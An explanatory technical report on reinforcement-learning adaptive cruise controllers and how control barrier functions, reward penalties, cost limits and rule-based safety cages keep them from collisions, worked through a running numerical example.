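# Reinforcement-learning adaptive cruise control and formal barrier constraints

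## What does a learned cruise controller do, and what counts as safe?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that holds the driver's chosen speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Carmakers began selling it in the 1990s, first with laser sensors and soon with radar and cameras. The driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. Conventional systems calculate acceleration with a formula whose constants engineers tune. Researchers have also trained neural networks to control the car's speed using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. These networks have saved fuel in simulation, but training alone does not rule out a collision. A common remedy is to add a component that checks each of the network's commands against a model of the two vehicles before it reaches the car. How much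 this helps depends on the task and on the definition of "safe".

### Two modes and a small model

The ISO standard for ACC, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), describes two modes. The car holds the set speed on a clear road and keeps a gap behind a slower vehicle. The system changes between the modes automatically, always following whichever demand gives the lower speed. In the simulated cars of *D4+* (2025), a PID controller (a formula that responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change) tracks the set speed, and a second rule keeps the distance. The switch has some hysteresis, a margin that stops the car from switching rapidly between modes near the boundary.

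The system needs the distance to the vehicle ahead, its own car's motion and the driver's settings. Radar measures distance and relative speed, while a camera system infers them from the image. No sensor can measure what the driver ahead will do next, and this causes most of the difficulty in proving anything about ACC.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, treat the two vehicles as points on a straight line. The ego vehicle, the one under control, has speed v_f. The lead vehicle, directly ahead, has speed v_l. The gap D is the distance between them, from the front of one to the rear of the other. With the ego acceleration a as the command, the model is:

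dD/dt = v_l − v_f

dv_f/dt = a

dv_l/dt = a_l

Here a_l is the lead vehicle's acceleration, which the controller cannot influence. In the original version, the command is wheel force, and the car's acceleration is that force minus a speed-dependent drag, divided by the car's mass. Real cars also respond late. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used a detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius with a control delay of 0.2 s, and approximated its remaining lag with a time constant of 0.1 s. The point-mass model omits both the delay and the lag.

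Papers differ on sign conventions. In this report, acceleration a is negative when the car brakes, and the braking limit b is positive, so a can never go below −b. Closing speed is v_f − v_l, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. Lin and colleagues use v_l − v_f instead.

The running example is an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 60 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The closing speed is 10 m/s.

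### Cruise control as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the controller is an agent that acts in short time steps, which last 0.1 s in the study by Lin and colleagues. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a single number rating the result. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

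The observation can be as short as the three numbers Lin and colleagues used: the error in the gap, the speed difference and the car's own acceleration. *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues, 2023), which used a simulated medium-duty truck, added the gear, the truck's mass, the slope of the road, the set speed and a flag for whether there is a vehicle within sensor range. The truck's agent chooses a wheel torque and a gear change, while Lin and colleagues' agent chooses only an acceleration, between −3 and 2 m/s². In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), the action is one number from −1 (maximum braking) to 1 (full throttle).

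Designers define good driving through the reward. Lin and colleagues gave equal weight to gap error, control effort and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Hailemichael and colleagues used a separate reward for each mode. With no vehicle in range, the reward depends mostly on how closely the truck holds the set speed, with smaller terms for fuel and smooth changes of torque and gear. With a vehicle in range, a gap term replaces the speed term, and another term discourages driving above the set speed. The gap term grows as the truck gets closer, to leave little room for other cars to cut in. That term alone is highest at a gap of zero, so something else has to keep the truck from hitting the vehicle ahead.

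A third design, in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026), combines the two modes in one target speed. When the gap is large, the target is the free-flow speed. Otherwise, it is the gap minus a standstill distance, divided by the desired time gap. The agent's penalty is the square of its deviation from the target, up to a cap. With a time gap of 2 s, a standstill distance of 5 m and a free-flow speed of 30 m/s, the target in the example state is (60 − 5)/2 = 27.5 m/s, and the penalty is 6.25 points unless the cap is lower. The formula omits the lead vehicle's speed, so the penalty at that instant would be the same behind a stationary truck. The agent can learn that closing speed matters only through the steps that follow.

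Many learned cruise controllers have two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the long-run reward of taking a given action in a given state, and training moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next step. Training then shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. After training, only the actor has to run in the car.

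Future rewards count for less than present ones. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, the values Lin and colleagues used, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value. In the example state, the cars would meet in six seconds if neither changed speed, and gentle braking would still be enough to prevent a collision. At that point, the collision penalty of −100 in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* would count as about −55, which is large but is still added to all the other rewards.

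Finally, the agent has to explore, because it learns how bad an action is by trying it. Lin and colleagues added a little random noise to each command. In the truck study, the actor gives a mean and a spread for the torque, and the system draws the command from that distribution. Hailemichael and colleagues point out that such exploration would be unacceptable on a public road, and both groups trained in simulation. Lin and colleagues ran a million steps, equal to almost 28 hours of driving, in 37 minutes on a desktop computer.

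### What designers hope to gain

The alternatives to a learned controller are PID control and model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model to find the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, applies the first one, and repeats the process at the next step. Hailemichael and colleagues argue that the fixed structure of both methods limits how far they can adapt over the vehicle's lifetime, and that MPC also needs a reliable forecast of the lead vehicle's motion. In simulation, their learned controller with a safety filter got 8.3% more miles per gallon than a PID controller on the highway and 7.9% more in the city.

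The comparison with MPC is less one-sided, because the network of Lin and colleagues computes faster but has a higher average cost. In one test episode, run in Python on the same machine, the network needed 0.7 s of computing time and the MPC versions needed between 66 and 182 s. A faster solver would probably narrow that ratio, but the network should stay faster because it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem while driving. Over 75 starting conditions within its training range, the network's average cost was 5.8% above the optimum. Lin and colleagues then simulated cut-ins in which the gap started 10 to 20 m shorter than desired, although training had covered gap errors of at most 5 m. The network's average cost rose to 17.2% above the optimum. MPC with a five-second horizon stayed within about 0.1% of the optimum in both cases.

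The ranking reversed when the model was wrong. On the detailed Prius simulation, with the lead vehicle following standard test cycles, MPC's control cost was 7.5% higher than the network's in city driving and 52.2% higher on the highway. The authors acknowledge that they used a basic form of MPC. They also left hard constraints (limits that the controller may never cross) out of both methods because nobody could guarantee that a learned policy would obey them, although handling such limits is one of MPC's main strengths. The study therefore provides good evidence about control cost and computing time, but very little about collisions.

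### Four meanings of "safe"

In the simplest sense, "safe" means that no collision happens, so the gap D stays above zero. Avoiding collisions is the ultimate goal, but a controller needs a constraint that takes effect earlier, because a car travelling at high speed one metre from the bumper ahead still satisfies D > 0.

A minimum time headway is a stricter requirement. Headway here is the gap divided by the ego speed, D/v_f, and must stay at or above a value τ. In the example state it is 60/30 = 2 s. (ISO calls this the time gap. Traffic engineers often measure headway from front edge to front edge, as in *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* (2022), which adds the lead vehicle's length and would give about 2.2 s behind a five-metre car.) Ames and colleagues take τ = 1.8 s from the old rule of "half the speedometer", which gives a gap of 54 m at 108 km/h. The ISO standard is more permissive,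 requiring the shortest gap a driver can select to be at least 0.8 s, or 24 m at this speed. ISO's *Transport information and control systems* (2002) had required 1 s. The draft of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, which would replace the 2018 edition, is out for ballot.

The two sources also differ in how strict the limit is. The 2018 standard allows the clearance to fall below the minimum temporarily in changing traffic. Ames and colleagues make headway a hard constraint and the set speed a soft one, so the controller departs from the set speed whenever the two conflict.

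Time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, takes the other vehicle's speed into account. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, D/(v_f − v_l), which gives the time until the vehicles collide if both keep their current speeds. In the example state it is 60/10 = 6 s. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) points out the well-known flaw that any gap, however small, counts as safe when the follower is no faster than the leader. Some analysts use the reciprocal, as *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) does, so that there is a value even when the cars are not closing, but a car tailgating at the leader's speed still counts as safe.

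Headway and time to collision can disagree completely. In all three rows below the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s.

| Lead speed | Gap | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 2 s | 6 s |
| 0 m/s | 60 m | 2 s | 2 s |
| 30 m/s | 6 m | 0.2 s | none (not closing) |

The first two rows are equally safe when judged by headway, even though the second has a stopped vehicle in the lane. (The standard does not require ACC to react to stationary objects.) The third row does not appear dangerous when judged by time to collision, but light braking by the lead vehicle could cause a crash.

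Both measures describe a single instant and leave out how hard the car can brake. The fourth meaning of safety, recoverability, includes it. A state is recoverable if some sequence of commands within the braking limit b avoids a collision under every lead-vehicle behaviour the model allows. Whether the example state qualifies depends on b and on how sharply the lead vehicle might stop. At 3 m/s², the strongest braking that Lin and colleagues allowed, a car needs 150 m to stop from 30 m/s. Ames and colleagues apply the same idea to headway and look for the states from which permitted braking can always preserve it.

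### Staying safe, and showing it

Each of these definitions gives a safe set, the collection of traffic states that satisfy it. The example state lies in the set "headway at least 1.8 s", with a gap six metres longer than required. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it uses up that margin in 0.6 s. The headway falls below the standard's 0.8 s after 3.6 s, and the cars collide after 6 s.

A system that starts in the set must also stay in it, a property called forward invariance. Invariance depends on the controller and the vehicle model as well as the set, so the same set can be invariant under one policy and not under another. Some sets are not invariant under any policy, because they contain states from which braking cannot prevent a collision. A control barrier function turns the invariance requirement into a limit on the acceleration command at each moment.

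A proof of forward invariance covers every starting state in the set and every lead-vehicle motion that the model allows, including combinations nobody thought to simulate. Crash-free tests only limit how high the collision rate is likely to be, and only for traffic like that in the tests. If a controller completes 1,000 independent random runs without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Hailemichael and colleagues report a test result when they say their filtered truck never crashed in training, but they base their claim to a guarantee on a separate worst-case calculation.

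Tests can nevertheless catch failures that a proof doesn't cover. Ames and colleagues assume a limit on how hard the lead vehicle can brake. If a real vehicle brakes harder, or if the radar mismeasures the gap, the cars may collide even though the theorem is true.

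## How did earlier learned cruise controllers avoid collisions, and where did that fall short?

Many learned cruise controllers have no barrier constraint. Their designers handle collision avoidance through the reward, a limit on the expected number of unsafe events, hand-written rules that override the network, or a conventional controller between the network and the wheels. Some systems combine several of these. The choice matters most when the network makes a mistake, because a reward term is used only during training, while a rule or conventional controller still runs in the car.

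### Collision avoidance in the reward

In *An ML-Aided Reinforcement Learning Approach for Challenging Vehicle Maneuvers* (2023), Selvaraj, Hegde and colleagues in Turin built a cooperative ACC, in which the cars also exchange data by radio. The agent chooses an acceleration ten times a second, normally between −2 and 1.47 m/s². Its reward has three terms, each between −1 and 1. The headway term peaks at 1.3 s and falls to −1 at 0.5 s, after a correction for the speed difference. The comfort term penalises jerk, and the stability term penalises wheel slip, the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the wheel over the road. A second learned model weights the three terms according to current conditions, so that stability can count for more on a slippery road. When the time to collision is 4 s or less, the comfort term drops out, so the agent can brake sharply without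 a jerk penalty.

None of the three terms penalises a crash itself. The headway term is at its lowest value at 0.5 s and stays there until contact. The agent therefore has a strong reason to avoid short headways, but below 0.5 s the term has the same value for a near miss as for a collision.

Selvaraj and colleagues tested the controller in one cut-in and one cut-out, in which the lead vehicle leaves the lane late and reveals a slower one. The time to collision never fell below 4 s in either. The headway stayed in the desired range for 78% of the cut-in and 69% of the cut-out, compared with 45% and 15% for a learned controller limited to a short list of accelerations. These are good results for difficult manoeuvres, but two chosen runs on a dry road cannot establish a collision rate. The results also depended partly on radio, because in the cut-out the car's own sensors detected the slower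 vehicle so late that, as Selvaraj and colleagues note, waiting for them could have been dangerous.

Lin and colleagues gave their agent no collision term. It also does not observe its own speed, so the network cannot work out the gap from the gap error. The target gap is a standstill distance plus one second of travel. A gap error of −20 m therefore leaves 10 m more than the standstill distance at 30 m/s, but 5 m less than that distance at 15 m/s, which could mean contact.

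In their drive-cycle tests, the gap still never fell far below its target. The most aggressive cycle, US06, contains sharper speed changes than the ego vehicle could match. On that cycle, the gap fell as much as 2.2 m below target with the network and 1.2 m with MPC, and rose as much as 27.2 m and 21.8 m above it, respectively. The two methods had similar cost-function values with control delays of up to 0.2 s, but at 0.4 s, which is typical of a combustion-engine truck, only MPC oscillated.

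*Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* has an explicit collision penalty, which applies when another vehicle is less than 14 m away lengthwise and less than 2.8 m away sideways. The penalty is the sum of two logarithms:

log₂(lengthwise distance / 14) + log₂(sideways distance / 2.8)

Neither logarithm can go below −20, and their sum has a weight of 20 in the reward. For a vehicle straight ahead, the sideways distance is close to zero, so the second logarithm drops to −20 as soon as the gap falls below 14 m, and the weighted penalty jumps from 0 to −400. Halving the gap to 7 m only takes the penalty to −420. In effect, the designers have set a minimum gap of 14 m, and the penalty for a much smaller gap is only slightly larger than the penalty for one just under 14 m.

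In the running example, the ego vehicle is closing on the lead vehicle at 10 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², the limit in this study, it needs 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m to match the lead vehicle's speed. If it is still closing at 10 m/s when the penalty first appears, a collision is already unavoidable unless the lead vehicle speeds up. The agent therefore has to learn to brake before there is any penalty, using the critic's estimate of future reward. It evidently did so in the study's scenarios, where the other vehicles start at 5 to 10 m/s. There were no collisions in 100 episodes of each of four scenarios, and the shortest reported time to collision was about 9 s, compared with about 4.7 s for a conventional combination of a car-following formula and a lane-change rule.

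### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

Suppose that following more closely earns an agent an extra 0.01 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra reward over 100 steps is worth

0.01 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.63

If a collision carries a penalty of 10 points and has probability p, the expected loss is 10p. Ignoring the reward that the agent loses after a crash, following closely gives the higher expected score whenever p is below about 6%. An agent that accepts a 5% chance of a collision is therefore correctly maximizing the reward its designer specified.

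That calculation counts the penalty in full. If the crash comes at the end of the 100 steps, discounting shrinks the penalty from 10 points to about 3.7, and the break-even probability rises to 17%. A larger penalty lowers the break-even probability, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. With a penalty of 1,000 points, counted in full, the agent still gains from following closely as long as the risk of a crash is below about one in 1,600.

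Very large penalties also make training harder. Lin and colleagues clipped the reward at −1 per step because sudden large changes make learning less stable. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* sets a minimum reward for a similar reason. Designers thus have a practical reason to limit the penalty meant to deter crashes.

When a crash ends the episode, the agent loses the rewards it would have earned afterward, and this loss can deter crashes much more than the collision penalty does. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that normally earns 1 point per step loses up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If most rewards are negative, as they are when the designer scores only errors, crashing instead lets the agent avoid further losses, so the collision penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that benefit.

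### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a separate account. At each step the agent receives a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. It has to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within a budget d:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. The training program raises λ whenever the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, and the budget has a clearer meaning than "minus 100 points". At any given moment, however, λ is still a penalty weight, so the arithmetic of the previous section applies.

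The budget also limits an average. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step with a headway below 1.8 s, and the designer allows violations in 1% of steps, or six seconds of a ten-minute drive. In the running example, an ego vehicle that holds its speed spends only 5.4 s below that headway before it hits the lead vehicle, so a drive that ends in a crash at the ten-minute mark can stay within the budget. Counting collisions directly avoids this problem, but a budget of 0.001 collisions per drive still permits one crash in a thousand drives. With a budget of zero, λ goes up after every crash and never comes down, and no finite number of training runs can confirm that the expected cost is zero.

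Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, point out that penalties and expected-cost limits can both allow violations, especially early in training or when traffic differs from that seen in training. Expected-cost limits allow early violations because λ rises only after the agent has incurred costs. Unless the designer starts λ at a high value, the agent has to do dangerous things before training discourages them.

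### Rules that override the network

A rule that runs in the car can correct a learned controller's wrong commands. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a short-horizon safety check to a network that makes driving decisions. The check also runs during training, where it keeps the agent from trying some dangerous actions.

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, studied this idea in detail for a car following another in a single lane. Their "safety cages" are two rules, one based on time headway and the other on time to collision, that set a minimum braking value between 0 (none) and 1 (full). The value changes linearly within each band in the table.

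| Minimum braking | Headway rule | Time-to-collision rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 1.6 s | above 2.5 s |
| Up to 0.5 | 1.6 to 1.0 s, starting at 0.2 | 2.5 to 1.5 s, starting at 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.0 to 0.5 s | 1.5 to 1.0 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

The car applies the network's braking command or one of the two minimums, whichever is largest. The cages can therefore add braking but never reduce it. Anyone can read and check the rules, which is impossible with a neural network's weights.

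Using both measures catches dangers that one alone would miss. A car tailgating at the lead vehicle's speed never triggers the time-to-collision rule, but the headway rule applies full braking at a headway of 0.2 s. In the running example, with a headway of 2 s and a time to collision of 6 s, neither rule applies yet. If the network does nothing, the headway rule starts to brake after 1.2 s, when the gap has shrunk to 48 m.

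The rules are less convincing when there is a stationary vehicle 60 m ahead. Suppose that full braking gives 9 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road, and that deceleration is proportional to the braking value. Full braking would stop the car in 50 m, with 10 m to spare. At a time to collision of 2 s, however, the rules demand only a quarter of full braking. If the network adds nothing, they reach full braking after about 1.4 s, when the car is still travelling at about 23 m/s with 23 m left. It would then need 29 m to stop, and it would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The thresholds are sensible judgements about risk, but nobody derived them from stopping distance, so they can let a recoverable state turn into a crash. (This case lies outside the traffic in the study, where lead vehicles drove at 17 to 40 m/s in training.)

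### What the cages did in training

Kuutti and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying near a headway of 2 s and for moving towards it. They trained each network for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes, with 25 decisions per second. The lead vehicle normally accelerated or braked at no more than 2 m/s², but about once an hour it braked hard, at 3 to 6 m/s². Road friction varied from episode to episode. To save time, they trained against a neural network that approximates CarMaker, a commercial vehicle simulator, and ran the ordinary driving tests in CarMaker itself.

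The agent without cages had 30 collisions in training, while the one with cages had none. The cages overrode dangerous commands and also gave the agent a signal to learn from, by deducting 0.1 points for each step in which it broke a rule. The agent with this penalty reached the best reward level soonest. An agent with cages but no penalty took longer, though all three ended at about the same level.

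The team then switched the cages off and ran every network through 120 five-minute drives. To see whether cages help a less capable network, they also trained one with a single hidden layer and no memory of earlier steps.

| Network | Cages in training | Drives ending in collision | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | no | 0 of 120 | 1.53 s |
| Large | yes | 0 of 120 | 1.69 s |
| Small | no | 120 of 120 | 0 s |
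| Small | yes | 0 of 120 | 0.79 s |

Training with the cages made little difference to the large network's final policy. Its shortest headway was slightly longer than without them, but its shortest distance fell from 15.3 m to 13.4 m. The small network learned to drive only when it was trained with the cages, and its shortest headway of 0.79 s was still well inside the range where they would have triggered hard braking. The team ran all these tests with the cages off, so the results show only what the networks had learned. A manufacturer would presumably leave the cages on, and the tests don't measure how safe the networks are in that case.

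### Tests with a hostile lead vehicle

Ordinary traffic seldom produces the situations in which a controller fails. Kuutti and colleagues therefore trained a second agent to drive the lead vehicle and rewarded it for making the ego vehicle's headway as short as possible. The reward is one divided by the headway, capped at 100, so it rises from 0.5 at a headway of 2 s to 10 at 0.1 s. In earlier work, the same method had produced more than 11,000 collisions involving learned driving systems.

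They trained three such adversaries against each network for 2,500 episodes, once with lead speeds of 17 to 40 m/s and once with speeds of 12 to 30 m/s, which make collisions easier to cause. Both large networks kept a safe distance throughout. The small network without cage training kept crashing. The small network with cage training avoided collisions, but in the lower speed range the adversary learned to shorten the following car's headway considerably.

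The paper's conclusion that the large networks can be considered safe even in critical edge cases is too strong. An adversary can miss possible collisions because it learns by the same trial and error as the controller and can settle on a mediocre strategy in the same way. It also varied only the lead vehicle's speed, within set limits, so the tests didn't include a misjudged gap or a car cutting in from the next lane.

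### A comparison under forced lane changes

Yan and colleagues did include vehicles that cut in. They compared several methods in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the ego vehicle can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane. The task is broader than ACC, and speeds are low, with the ego vehicle limited to 10 m/s. In the adversarial version, a vehicle in the next lane may suddenly force its way into the ego vehicle's lane. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision on a two-lane road.

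| Where collision avoidance sits | During ordinary training | Ordinary traffic, after training | Adversarial traffic, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Limit on expected cost | 89.5% | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 91.4% | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Check of each action against a safe distance | 100% | 100% | 38.0% |
| Yan and colleagues' own method | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

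The reward-only agent did so badly that its penalty may have been poorly tuned, and the comparison comes from the team that designed the winning method. The ranking also depends on the task, and rewards are not always the weakest option. When the car had to merge from a slip road in ordinary traffic, the reward-only agent avoided collisions in 97.3% of episodes, compared with 57.1% for the expected-cost limit and 48.2% for the rule-based takeover.

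The action check's fall from 100% to 38% is more informative. The check goes through the network's actions in order of preference and carries out the first one that leaves a safe distance, which the paper defines as enough room for the ego vehicle to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. A vehicle that swerves in from the next lane can suddenly remove that room, whatever action the ego vehicle had just chosen. The new method applies the same kind of distance rule but chooses among several networks, and it still crashed in about 7% of adversarial episodes. On a road with more than two lanes, the figure was 13.4%.

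### A conventional controller beneath the network

Learned controllers often sit above a conventional one, but the lower controller may do very little for safety. In the Turin car, a lower-level controller carries out the acceleration chosen by the network. In the CARLA experiments, the simulator's standard vehicle control turns a decision such as "faster" into pedal and steering movements. Such controllers carry out a dangerous command as accurately as a sensible one, so if the network commands more speed ten metres behind a lorry, the car speeds up.

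A complete factory ACC limits the harm a network can do if the network can change only the set speed and the gap setting. The factory system follows whichever of the speed and gap demands gives the lower speed, so a set speed of 40 m/s behind a lead vehicle at 20 m/s does not make the car close the gap. At worst, the network can select the shortest gap setting, which is at least 0.8 s under the ISO standard, or abruptly lower the set speed with traffic behind. It cannot make the car brake harder than the factory system allows. The car also keeps the factory system's limitations, for example with stationary objects.

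In November 2022, Jang and colleagues ran reinforcement-learning cruise controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville, aiming to damp the stop-and-go waves that waste fuel in dense traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the experiment the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic. The CIRCLES consortium organised it, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) cites the consortium's account.

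In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for the same highway, I-24, by replaying the recorded movements of real cars in a one-lane simulation. The agent observed the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead, plus the state of traffic further down the road. With 4% of vehicles using the policy, simulated fuel consumption fell by more than 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. Replaying real traffic makes the training realistic, but the lead vehicle never brakes harder than the drivers in the recordings did.

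A road test can show how well a network avoids collisions on its own only if the network controls acceleration directly and neither the driver nor the factory adaptive cruise control (ACC) intervenes. If the factory ACC keeps control of the gap, a test without crashes is evidence about the network, the ACC and the driver together.

### How far rewards and testing can go

There is a serious case for relying on careful rewards and extensive testing without a hard constraint. The large network that Kuutti and colleagues trained without cages drove for ten hours without a collision, kept longer minimum headways than CarMaker's built-in driver (1.53 s against 1.05 s) and withstood the adversaries. A reward can also account for effects that a simple vehicle model omits, such as the wheel slip in the Turin study. Simulation is also fast enough that, at Lin and colleagues' training speed, 3,000 hours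 of driving would take less than three days on one desktop computer.

A test without collisions still puts an upper limit on the crash probability. If every run has the same independent probability p of a crash, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For the 120 drives in CarMaker, the limit is 2.5% per five-minute drive. If the 3,000 simulated hours passed without a crash, they would lower the limit to one crash per 1,000 hours.

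The bound's value depends on how many different dangerous situations the runs include. The ten hours in CarMaker included about ten episodes of hard braking by the lead vehicle, since these came once an hour on average. Avoiding a crash in all ten is compatible with a crash rate of up to 26% per hard-braking event. In *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*, the formula would give a bound of 3% for each scenario after 100 episodes without a collision. But each scenario has fixed starting positions and speeds, and in three of the four the other vehicles never change speed. Unless the agent's own actions vary, repeating such a scenario 100 times provides little more evidence than running it once.

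Even with properly random runs, the bound applies to an average over the tested traffic, not to any particular state. If a policy always crashes in one situation that occurs once in 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing it. The bound also applies only to the trained network that was tested, so the count of clean runs has to restart from zero after any retraining. Lin and colleagues found that their algorithm produced a slightly different policy each time, so they trained it three times and kept the best.

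Testing a finished policy cannot prevent crashes while the agent is still learning on the road. Hailemichael and colleagues, who compared reward shaping with a safety filter, kept such exploration to a simulated truck. The 30 training collisions in the study by Kuutti and colleagues happened in at most 417 hours of simulated driving, or at least one every 14 hours on average. The cages prevented all 30, which is a strong argument for checking commands during learning. To cover untested states, though, the thresholds of such a check have to follow from the motion of the two vehicles and the braking available.

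## How does a barrier constraint correct an unsafe command?

A control barrier function (CBF) converts a safety requirement, such as a minimum headway, into an upper limit on the car's acceleration. The car's computer keeps recalculating the limit from the gap and both cars' speeds. If the network proposes a higher acceleration, the car applies the limit instead. Unlike the thresholds of the safety cages, this limit follows from the equations of motion.

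### Where the method came from

The mathematics dates from the 1940s, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues recount in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). It uses a function h that is positive inside a set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, a system stays in the set exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary. In the 2000s, researchers used closely related functions called barrier certificates to verify the safety of systems without a control input. Wieland and Allgöwer extended the idea to controlled systems in 2007. Their condition requires a command that keeps h from decreasing anywhere in the set, which is too strict for cruise control. A car 500 m behind a slower lorry would have to brake at once, because closing the gap reduces h.

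In 2014, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed that condition in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, letting h decrease inside the set, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Their simulated car, with a set speed of 24 m/s, started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a vehicle travelling at a constant 13.9 m/s. It sped up to the set speed, then slowed to match the lead vehicle as the gap shrank, and its headway never fell below 1.8 s. In the longer journal paper, printed in 2017, Ames and colleagues allowed the lead vehicle's speed to vary and also applied the method to lane keeping.

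Neither paper used a learned controller. Both track the set speed using a control Lyapunov function, a measure of error that the controller tries to shrink at a chosen rate. Here the error is the squared difference between the car's speed and the set speed. At each instant the computer looks for the wheel force that best serves this goal while satisfying the headway constraint. A slack variable lets the controller fall short of the speed goal, but the headway constraint has no slack. Replacing the speed goal with a neural network's command leaves the headway constraint unchanged, which is why this method from conventional control theory carried over so easily to reinforcement learning.

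### The headway limit, step by step

The current definition, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state it in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, starts with a smooth function h and the safe set of all states where h ≥ 0. The function is a CBF if, in every state of that set, at least one permitted command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a continuous function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. It sets how fast h may fall. Most designers choose a straight line, α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant measured per second. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which has the same symbol.)

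For a minimum headway τ, the requirement D/v_f ≥ τ becomes D − τv_f ≥ 0 after multiplying by the ego speed. The barrier function is therefore

h = D − τv_f

It measures, in metres, how much longer the gap is than it needs to be. The gap changes at the rate v_l − v_f and the ego speed changes at the rate a, so

dh/dt = v_l − v_f − τa

The acceleration a appears in this expression, which means that a command can influence h immediately. Braking makes a negative and raises dh/dt, because a slower car needs a shorter gap. Substituting into the CBF condition gives

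v_l − v_f − τa ≥ −γh

and solving for a gives the limit:

a ≤ (v_l − v_f + γh) / τ

In the running example (30 m/s, 60 m behind a vehicle at 20 m/s), τ = 1.8 s gives h = 60 − 54 = 6 m, and v_l − v_f is −10 m/s. With γ = 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit is (−10 + 3)/1.8 = −3.9 m/s², so the car must brake at 3.9 m/s² or harder. With γ = 1 per second, the limit is (−10 + 6)/1.8 = −2.2 m/s². Under the older condition, which never allows h to decrease, the limit is −10/1.8 = −5.6 m/s², and it would be the same with a gap of 600 m.

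When the command is wheel force, the limit also includes drag, but the rest of the derivation is the same. For the 1,650 kg car in the 2014 simulation, drag at 30 m/s is about 375 N, so an acceleration limit of −2.2 m/s² corresponds to a wheel force of about −3,300 N.

### Why the car stays in the safe set

Suppose the car always obeys the limit, so that dh/dt + γh ≥ 0 at every moment. Multiplying by e^(γt) turns the left-hand side into the derivative of a single quantity:

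d/dt (h e^(γt)) = (dh/dt + γh) e^(γt) ≥ 0

The quantity h e^(γt) therefore never decreases, and

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt)

If h starts at or above zero, it stays at or above zero, a property called forward invariance. In the running example with γ = 1, the six-metre margin is still at least 2.2 m after one second and 0.3 m after three. It can approach zero but never becomes negative, so the headway never falls below 1.8 s.

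This calculation does not assume that the lead vehicle moves in any particular way. The limit on a changes with the lead vehicle's speed v_l. If the lead vehicle brakes hard, the limit can become very low, and the guarantee then holds only if the ego vehicle can brake hard enough to meet it.

The general theorem also covers other barrier functions and curved choices of α, under additional conditions. Wang and colleagues require the gradient of h (its rates of change with respect to each state variable) to be non-zero wherever h = 0. The headway barrier meets this condition because its rate of change with respect to the gap is always 1. Its cube, (D − τv_f)³, defines the same safe set but has a zero gradient on the boundary. The cube's time derivative there is therefore zero whatever the car does, so a car leaving the safe set would still pass Nagumo's boundary test.

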